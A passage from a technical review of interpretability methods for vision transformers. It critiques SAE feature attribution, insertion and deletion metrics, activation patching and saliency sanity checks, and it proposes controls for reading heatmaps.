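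A typical SAE feature is inactive on most patches, so the baseline of ranking patches by activation leaves most of them tied. An attribution method ranks every patch, and some of its advantage over the baseline may come from ordering the patches where the feature is inactive.

Han and colleagues left out the result of a deletion test, which removes the most important patches first. They explain in a poster about the work that the activation dropped to zero immediately and every method got the same score. The paper's evidence therefore shows that the traced patches are better at restoring a feature, but not that the feature depends on them more than on the patches where it is most active.

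Starting from a blank image can also distort insertion scores. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested insertion on ResNet50 with 11 ways of filling in missing pixels and found that 80% of the score came from images far outside the model's normal range. An attribution method can therefore score well by choosing patches that quickly bring the image into that range, even if other patches matter more in the full photograph. The problem may be worse for an SAE feature, because the SAE learned from tokens of complete photographs.

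Deletion scores have a different weakness, because they depend on what replaces the deleted values. Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement changed the ranking of attribution methods, in a vision transformer as well as in ResNet50. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, where integrated gradients are among the best methods if zeros replace the missing values, but plain gradients are among the best if the test adds uniform noise instead.

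The pattern of visible pixels can itself act as evidence. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised attribution maps for DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer. Without constraints, the optimised attributions made the model predict the target class from an entirely black input 99.5% of the time. A constrained version reduced this to 0.1%. Han and colleagues did not optimise their maps for the insertion score, so they avoid the extreme form of this problem. Even so, a high insertion score does not prove that the selected pixels contain the evidence.

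### The "Despair" feature

The "Despair" feature is number 6,824 in one of these SAEs. In the four images that activate it most, the activation is scattered over distant regions with no obvious connection. In the example with the bare floor, Han and colleagues used AttnLRP to trace the activation to the spilled pills.

Someone who saw only the most active patches might label the feature "floor" or dismiss it as noise. Spilled pills better explain the images as a group, but the researchers report that the feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

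The ERF supports part of this account, because it is good evidence that the pills contributed to the activation on the floor. But as the two-object example shows, an ERF of an image that contains both elements can't establish the "only when" claim, which is about images that lack one of them. The direct test would be to replace the pills with more floor, then restore them and change the expression on the face. The word "despair" needs further evidence, because a feature for pills near unhappy faces need not represent an emotion.

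The earlier paper wrote of causes, but the 2026 paper makes a slightly weaker claim. It calls the pills the "attributional driver" of the feature and describes an ERF as attributional evidence. The method's name also changed, from Causal Feature Explanation to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. AttnLRP gives each patch in an ERF a list of positive and negative contributions. When the researchers need a single score, they use the list's vector length, which discards the signs. A patch that strongly suppresses a feature could then look as important as one that activates it.

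Other examples are easier to check by eye. One feature in layer 22 is active on patches that seem arbitrary, but its ERFs highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. "Three" is a plausible label, which the active patches alone would hardly suggest. For a "roaring face" feature, tracing shows that an open mouth is not enough and the eyes and nose also matter.

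Tracing also helps with features that are active only on the CLS token, which a heatmap doesn't show. Han and colleagues found such features for white-brown fur, a beige glow and low image resolution.

### How often the cause is somewhere else

To estimate how common such cases are, Han and colleagues looked through the first 100 features of each layer. They flagged a feature if its most active patches did not match its ERF. Before layer 9 they found few, and all of those were active only on the CLS token. The share rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

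The trend fits how attention works, since each layer gives a token another chance to take in information from other tokens. The exact figure is much less certain. The researchers judged every case by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective, and using another attribution method to compute the ERFs might have changed some of their decisions. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, 14 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 22%.

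The 100 features may not be a random sample. The paper describes them as the first 100, while the poster describes them as the "first 100 random" ones. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, many of which arrange their features in nested groups, with the broadest and most common first. If these do too, the first 100 could differ systematically from the thousands that follow. The "despair" feature is not among the first 100.

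Even in the worst layer, about 86% of the features were most active near the patches that caused the activation. For SAE features in this model, the activation map is a reasonable first guess at the cause, especially in early layers, but it is wrong often enough in late layers to need checking. If some of the flagged features in layer 22 are active only on the CLS token, as in the early layers, the mismatch rate among features that are active on patches is below 14%.

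These figures do not apply to cosine heatmaps made with text. *TraceCLIP* tested a CLIP model of the same size and found that these heatmaps usually peaked outside the object. An SAE feature can be active on the object even when the text direction for the same concept matches the background.

### From the feature to the output

An ERF links the image to the feature but does not show whether the output uses the feature. Setting the feature's activation z_k to zero and measuring the change in the output y would test this, but it takes a separate run for every feature. Researchers therefore often estimate the change from the gradient:

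$$y - y\big|_{z_k = 0} \;\approx\; z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}$$

The activation measures how much of the feature is present, and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to it.

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) tests this estimate on SAE features of CLIP's final CLS token by deleting features in order of estimated importance and measuring how well the image still matches the text. The area under the curve (lower is better) was 16.8 with this estimate, at least 19 with activation alone, and more than 25 in random order. Activation alone therefore gives some information about importance, and the gradient adds more.

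Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, uses the same product to score patches. The method, feature-gradient attribution, starts from TransMM, which combines attention weights with their gradients to find the patches that influence a prediction. At selected layers, it gives each patch t the score

$$s_t = \sum_k f_{tk}\,(d_k \cdot g_t)$$

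where f_tk is the activation of feature k on the patch, d_k is the feature's decoder vector and g_t is the gradient of the class score with respect to the token. After standardising the scores within the image to ŝ_t, the method turns each one into a gate

$$w_t = c^{\tanh(\kappa\,\hat{s}_t)}$$

and multiplies the attention to that patch by it. With c = 10, a gate can strengthen a patch tenfold or weaken it to a tenth. The constant κ determines how quickly the gates approach those limits.

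Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. SaCo, one of the two measures in the table, replaces groups of patches one group at a time and checks whether groups with higher scores affect the prediction more. The other is the correlation between the total score of 20 random patches and the change in the output after replacing them. Higher values are better for both.

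| Dataset | Measure | TransMM | With feature gates | With a shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The gates improved every score, but on a third measure, which removes patches in order of importance, the gains were smaller (1.8% to 10.8%) and not statistically significant for endoscopy. Gates based on activations alone helped only modestly, and gates based on gradients alone mostly did no better than TransMM.

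The shuffled decoder assigns each feature the decoder vector of another. Šula concludes from its lower scores that the meaning of the features is essential. The algebra points to a simpler explanation. As the supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a later paper on the method, shows, the score equals

$$s_t = g_t \cdot \sum_k f_{tk}\,d_k = g_t \cdot \hat{x}_t$$

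where x̂_t is the SAE's reconstruction of the token, without the constant offset. The individual features disappear from the total. Any SAE that rebuilds the tokens accurately would give nearly the same gates, whether or not a person could interpret its features, and shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction along with the meanings. A better control is the gradient times the original token, which requires no SAE and differs from s_t only by the gradient's product with whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

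The separate terms of the sum still show which features raise or lower a patch's score. A feature for animal fur raised the scores of patches in pictures of border collies but lowered them in pictures of Pekinese dogs. A bright patch on an activation map can therefore count for one class and against another. The gates also made mistakes, such as suppressing a giant panda's fur.

### Transplanting a patch's activations

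Gradients only predict what an intervention would do. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAAP, a method that intervenes directly. CAAP runs the model on the real image and on a blank one and saves the tokens from both runs. For each patch, it then copies the real image's tokens for that patch and its eight neighbours into the blank run and records the resulting score for the target class. It copies tokens in the first two-thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in a Large model) and lets the rest run normally.

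The researchers chose that range because an object's patch tokens attend mostly to one another up to the middle layers of CLIP and attend more to the background in later layers. Copying a patch without its neighbours worked worst, apparently because one token contains too little evidence. The colour of the blank image made little difference.

They compared CAAP with ten other attribution methods on ImageNet. Each cell gives CAAP's result first, followed by the best result from any other method:

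| Model | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top point on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.7 / 48.6 | 73.4 / 71.8 | 73.4 / 53.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 34.4 / 44.3 | 75.9 / 75.8 | 74.2 / 56.3 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.1 / 49.2 | 80.1 / 78.0 | 41.4 / 45.3 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.6 / 31.8 | 64.8 / 69.5 | 82.8 / 70.3 |

CAAP had the best deletion score on all four models, but on insertion its lead on CLIP was negligible and another method beat it on DeiT3. The location of the highest-scoring point depends heavily on the method. On DeiT3, the share of images in which that point fell on the object ranged from 3.1% to 82.8% across the 11 methods.

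A high CAAP score is good evidence that a patch's tokens can support the prediction, but it does not prove that the model needs them, since other patches may carry the same information. The transplanted tokens also come from a run in which attention had already mixed information between patches. If a token over bare floor contained information about a dog by layer 16, CAAP would highlight the floor. CAAP therefore shows which tokens hold the evidence, while an ERF estimates which parts of the image it came from.

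Ma and colleagues found that certain background patches in DINOv2-L take in the most information from the CLS token in layers 13 to 15, which are among the layers that CAAP copies. This may help explain the weak result for DINOv2. Stopping the copying at layer 12 would test this explanation.

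## Checks to run before interpreting a heatmap

Tracing a score back to the pixels or transplanting tokens between images requires running the model again. Simpler checks, done first, can explain many bright patches. The table lists six, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | Extra work | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Use one colour scale for all images | None | The plotting software stretched a narrow range of scores |
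| Subtract a dataset mean | One average, computed once | The patch is bright because of the component that all tokens share |
| Map the token norms | One calculation on the saved tokens | The patch is a high-norm token |
| Map random directions and unrelated features | One matrix multiplication | The patch would stand out for almost any direction |
| Draw the same map at other layers | More saved tokens and a new direction for each layer | The pattern is a quirk of one layer |
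| Map images without the concept | New images to find and run | The direction scores just as high when the concept is absent |

For the norm map, Wyatt and colleagues divide each token's norm by the image's median and use a logarithmic colour scale, which shows long tokens clearly without hiding the rest. The norm map should come from the same layer as the heatmap, because the longest tokens can change between layers. In SigLIP 2, 80% of the five longest tokens in the final block were already among the five longest at block 6, but only 3.1% were at block 3. A token with an ordinary norm can still contain information from elsewhere in the image.

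Comparing layers helps because a patch of sky has its own colour and texture from the start, but information about an aeroplane can reach it only through attention. An "aeroplane" score that appears on the sky only in later layers suggests that the information came from other patches. The comparison should use centred scores, since the shared component also tends to grow in late layers.

Scoring images that lack the concept shows how high patches can score by chance. Suppose the brightest patch in a photograph scores 0.24. If 60 of 200 similar photographs without the concept also contain a patch above 0.24, the score is weak evidence that the concept is present. This check works with raw scores or scores centered using a dataset mean, but not with scores centered using each image's own mean.

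### What a random direction scores

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the cosine between two vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. With m components, its average is 0 and its variance is 1/m. To see why, rotate both vectors until one lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first component of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's m components sum to 1, so each has an average of 1/m. For 768 components, the standard deviation is

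$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

More than 99% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations, or ±0.11, and the paper treats anything outside that range as significant.

A threshold of 0.11 suits a single pair of vectors, but the brightest patch is the highest of 196 scores. If the scores were independent, at least one patch would score above 0.11 against a random direction in about 23% of images.

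The scores are not independent, however. Across random directions, the correlation between two patches' scores equals the cosine between their tokens, so similar tokens rise and fall together. If the average cosine between the patches of an image is c̄, the typical spread of scores within one map is

$$\sigma_{\text{map}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{c}}{768}}$$

In the Base model that Krishna Kumar measured, c̄ rose from 0.21 after the third block to 0.69 after the last, so the spread fell from 0.032 to 0.020. A patch that scores 0.06 above the rest is therefore more unusual after the last block than after the third.

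A token unlike all the others stands out on the heatmap for any direction. Suppose ordinary patches have cosines of 0.8 with one another and 0.1 with one odd patch. The cosines of two ordinary patches with a random direction typically differ by 0.023, while those of an ordinary patch and the odd one typically differ by 0.048. The odd patch will therefore be unusually bright on some control maps and unusually dark on others.

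Uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real feature directions tend to lie where the tokens vary most. If centred tokens and feature directions both spread evenly over the same 50 of 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, and a peak of 0.3 is unremarkable. The standard deviation therefore has to be measured for the model, layer and type of direction in use.

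Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) draw more realistic random directions. They estimate the covariance matrix of 100,000 tokens, draw vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance and scale them to length 1. Unrelated SAE features or class names are a stricter control, because they also share any bias in how researchers obtained the direction. The empty text that Li and colleagues gave to CLIP was a control of this kind.

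A reader can then compare the map's peak with the peaks of the control maps. If 5 of 199 control maps peak at least as high, the share, counting the map itself, is (5 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 3%. It also helps to count how often the control maps peak at the same patch. If all 196 patches were equally likely to be the peak, any given patch would be the peak in about one of the 199 control maps.

This comparison is needed even when the heatmap is easy to read. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored up to 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The other parts could still learn, and the experiments used language models, so the result doesn't show that a random direction gives a readable heatmap in a vision model. But it does mean that a readable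 heatmap is only weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction.

### Randomising the model and the labels

Controls like these go back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested maps meant to show which parts of an image matter to a classifier's prediction. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised them. If a map barely changes in either test, it can't explain what the original network learned.

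Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. The signed scores no longer correlated with the originals, but someone judging by eye would have missed the change.

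*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result depends on the task. If an image contains a single centred object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and their similarity is no evidence for or against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built images from two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only one of the two. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the check.

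*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that the randomisation test gives an excellent score to a map of pure noise, which changes completely when the weights change but explains nothing. The paper also reports that randomising a layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores correlated with the originals, because skip connections carry earlier activations past the randomised layer. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. The residual stream of a vision transformer also carries earlier activations past each layer, so the objection should apply there too.

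Given these criticisms, the test is useful as a minimum requirement but not for ranking methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to patch-level maps from a transformer called HiT and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. This shows that the maps depend on the learned weights, but noise would give the same result.

Adapting the tests to a cosine heatmap takes some care:

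- **Random weights.** Randomising layers above the one where the researcher reads the tokens can't change the map, so the process has to start at that layer and work down. The old direction has no meaning in the altered network, so a map that uses it will change whether or not the original was any good. The researcher should fit a new direction to the randomised tokens. If the new "dog" map still picks out the dog, the original map's success may owe more to image contrast and the architecture than to learned features.
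- **Shuffled labels.** For a probe or a difference of means, the researcher can shuffle which images count as containing the concept and compute the direction again. Shuffling whole images preserves the differences between images that a real training set would also contain. Repeating this many times gives control directions that reflect the tokens' actual spread.

The comparison should keep the signs of the scores, since an inverted map and its mirror image look identical once the signs are gone.

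### A bright patch of empty sky

Suppose a photograph shows an airliner in a clear sky, and the map for an "airliner" direction peaks on an empty patch near the corner. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Scoring artefact:** the patch contains no unusual amount of the feature, but its token is short, or a few large components dominate the cosine.
- **Stored image-wide information:** attention has brought information about the airliner into the sky token.
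- **Off-object feature:** the direction means something like "there is an airliner elsewhere in this image", as Fel and colleagues propose for their "Elsewhere" features.
- **Real background feature:** the direction represents sky, perhaps because most of the airliners used to find it were flying.

The predictions below are reasoning from the evidence in earlier sections, not the results of a published test.

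| Explanation | Remove the airliner and fill the gap with sky | Keep the airliner and replace the sky with forest | Try unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring artefact | The score stays about the same | The score depends on the new token's length and large components | The same patch is unusually bright or dark on many maps |
| Stored image-wide information | The score falls | Some background patch still scores high, perhaps a different one | The patch may be bright for other things in the picture, but not for things that are absent |
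| Off-object feature | The score falls across the background | Most of the forest scores high, with a gap over the airliner | No consistent pattern |
| Real background feature | The score stays, and the filled area becomes bright too | The score disappears | The patch is bright only for related directions, such as "cloud" |

Removing the airliner from the image separates the explanations that depend on it from those that don't. Stored information and an off-object feature are the hardest to tell apart, and distinguishing them requires the earlier leakage test, which looks for the direction in the object's own tokens.

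A patch's score can also have several causes at once, so the size of the change matters. Suppose the sky patch scores 0.24, and similar patches in photographs without aircraft average 0.06. If removing the airliner lowers the score to 0.08, about 89% of the excess over that average depended on the airliner (0.16 out of 0.18). If the score falls only to 0.17, the airliner accounts for about 39%, and something else would have to explain the rest.

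Editing an image can change its tokens regardless of what is removed. A useful control is to cut out a piece of empty sky the size of the airliner and fill the gap with the same software. If this lowers the score just as much, the airliner was not the cause. It also helps to record the highest score anywhere on the background, because an edit may move stored information to another patch.

### Land and water features in CLIP

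In their study of steering CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found SAE features for land and water backgrounds. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photos and placed on backgrounds from other photos. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background can mislead because it correlates with the type of bird without determining it. CLIP classified 68.81% of the images correctly overall, but only 22.43% in the group where it did worst.

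The researchers selected features that were more active, on average, in images with one kind of background than with the other. They then set these features to zero in one layer at a time. When they chose features to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy, the highest worst-group accuracy was 24.61%, in layer 2. Allowing a loss of up to 4% in the other groups raised it to 36.6%, in layer 5. Suppressing random features in the same SAEs left it at 22.43%.

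This is evidence that CLIP uses background features when it classifies birds. If a map for one of these features is bright on water, the brightness may be correct, and it should remain after someone removes the bird. But the selection used averages over whole images, so it doesn't show which patches activate the features. The random control is also rather weak. Only about 1% of the SAE features are active on a typical patch, so most of the randomly chosen ones were probably already at zero.

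The best layers for blond hair were 7 to 9, while those for land and water came earlier. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features are easier to separate before the network mixes them with others. This fits the idea that a real background feature should appear in early maps as well as late ones.

### Blurring patches and suppressing features

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) tests both the image regions and the features behind its maps. Its model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, is a convolutional network that recognises 70 families of aircraft, so the study's procedure is more useful here than its numbers. It examines eight SAE features, including ones for landing gear and cabin windows, on the 50 patches where each is most active.

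The study blurs the selected patch or suppresses the feature, and compares the result with a random patch or feature. The table gives the average drop in the correct class's score before the softmax:

| Change | Selected patch or feature | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| Blur a 3×3 block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Suppress the feature at one location | 0.007 | 0.000 |
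| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 |

Blurring the larger block around the selected patch changed the predicted class in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. Suppressing a feature never changed the class. The regions therefore matter to the prediction, but no single feature accounts for much of their importance. Blurring a wheel removes all the information the network could get from that part of the image, while suppressing a "landing gear" feature removes only one component of it.

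In the study, blurring only the selected patch lowered the feature's activation by 0.310, while blurring the whole block lowered it by 1.578. Much of what activates these features evidently lies in neighbouring patches, even in a network whose maps look well localised.

Both controls could be stricter. A random patch may show sky or runway, so part of the difference may come from comparing aircraft with background. Another patch on the same aircraft would be a fairer comparison. As in the CLIP experiment, a random feature is probably inactive at the chosen location, so suppressing it would do nothing. A better control would be another feature that is active there at similar strength.

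### Overlap with an object box

Many papers score a map by how much of it falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. The box records only where the object is, so it can't show what the model used. Binder and colleagues distinguish these localisation tests from faithfulness tests, which change the input and check whether the model responds as the map predicts.

A heatmap can overlap an object's bounding box without being faithful to the model. A spot painted in the centre of every ImageNet picture would score well on overlap, although it ignores the model. A faithful map can also miss the box. If CLIP calls a landbird a waterbird because of the lake behind it, an accurate map of that decision should highlight the lake.

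Pruning experiments by Wyatt and colleagues show how far overlap and the model's behaviour can diverge. The researchers divide the share of a map's positive scores that falls outside the box by the share of patches outside it. Evenly spread scores give a ratio of 1, and lower ratios mean the scores are more concentrated on the object. For SigLIP 2, pruned at block 6, protecting the five longest tokens lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.36, but when five random tokens were protected, it was 1.02.

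The unpruned model was the same in every case, so the better overlap came only from changing the intervention.

Removing the CLS and register tokens at block 6 of DINOv3 reduced the share of random prunings that preserved the original prediction from 49.4% to 3.9%, but raised the overlap measure only from 0.30 to 0.41. The map still lay mostly on the object, even though the model rarely reproduced its original prediction.
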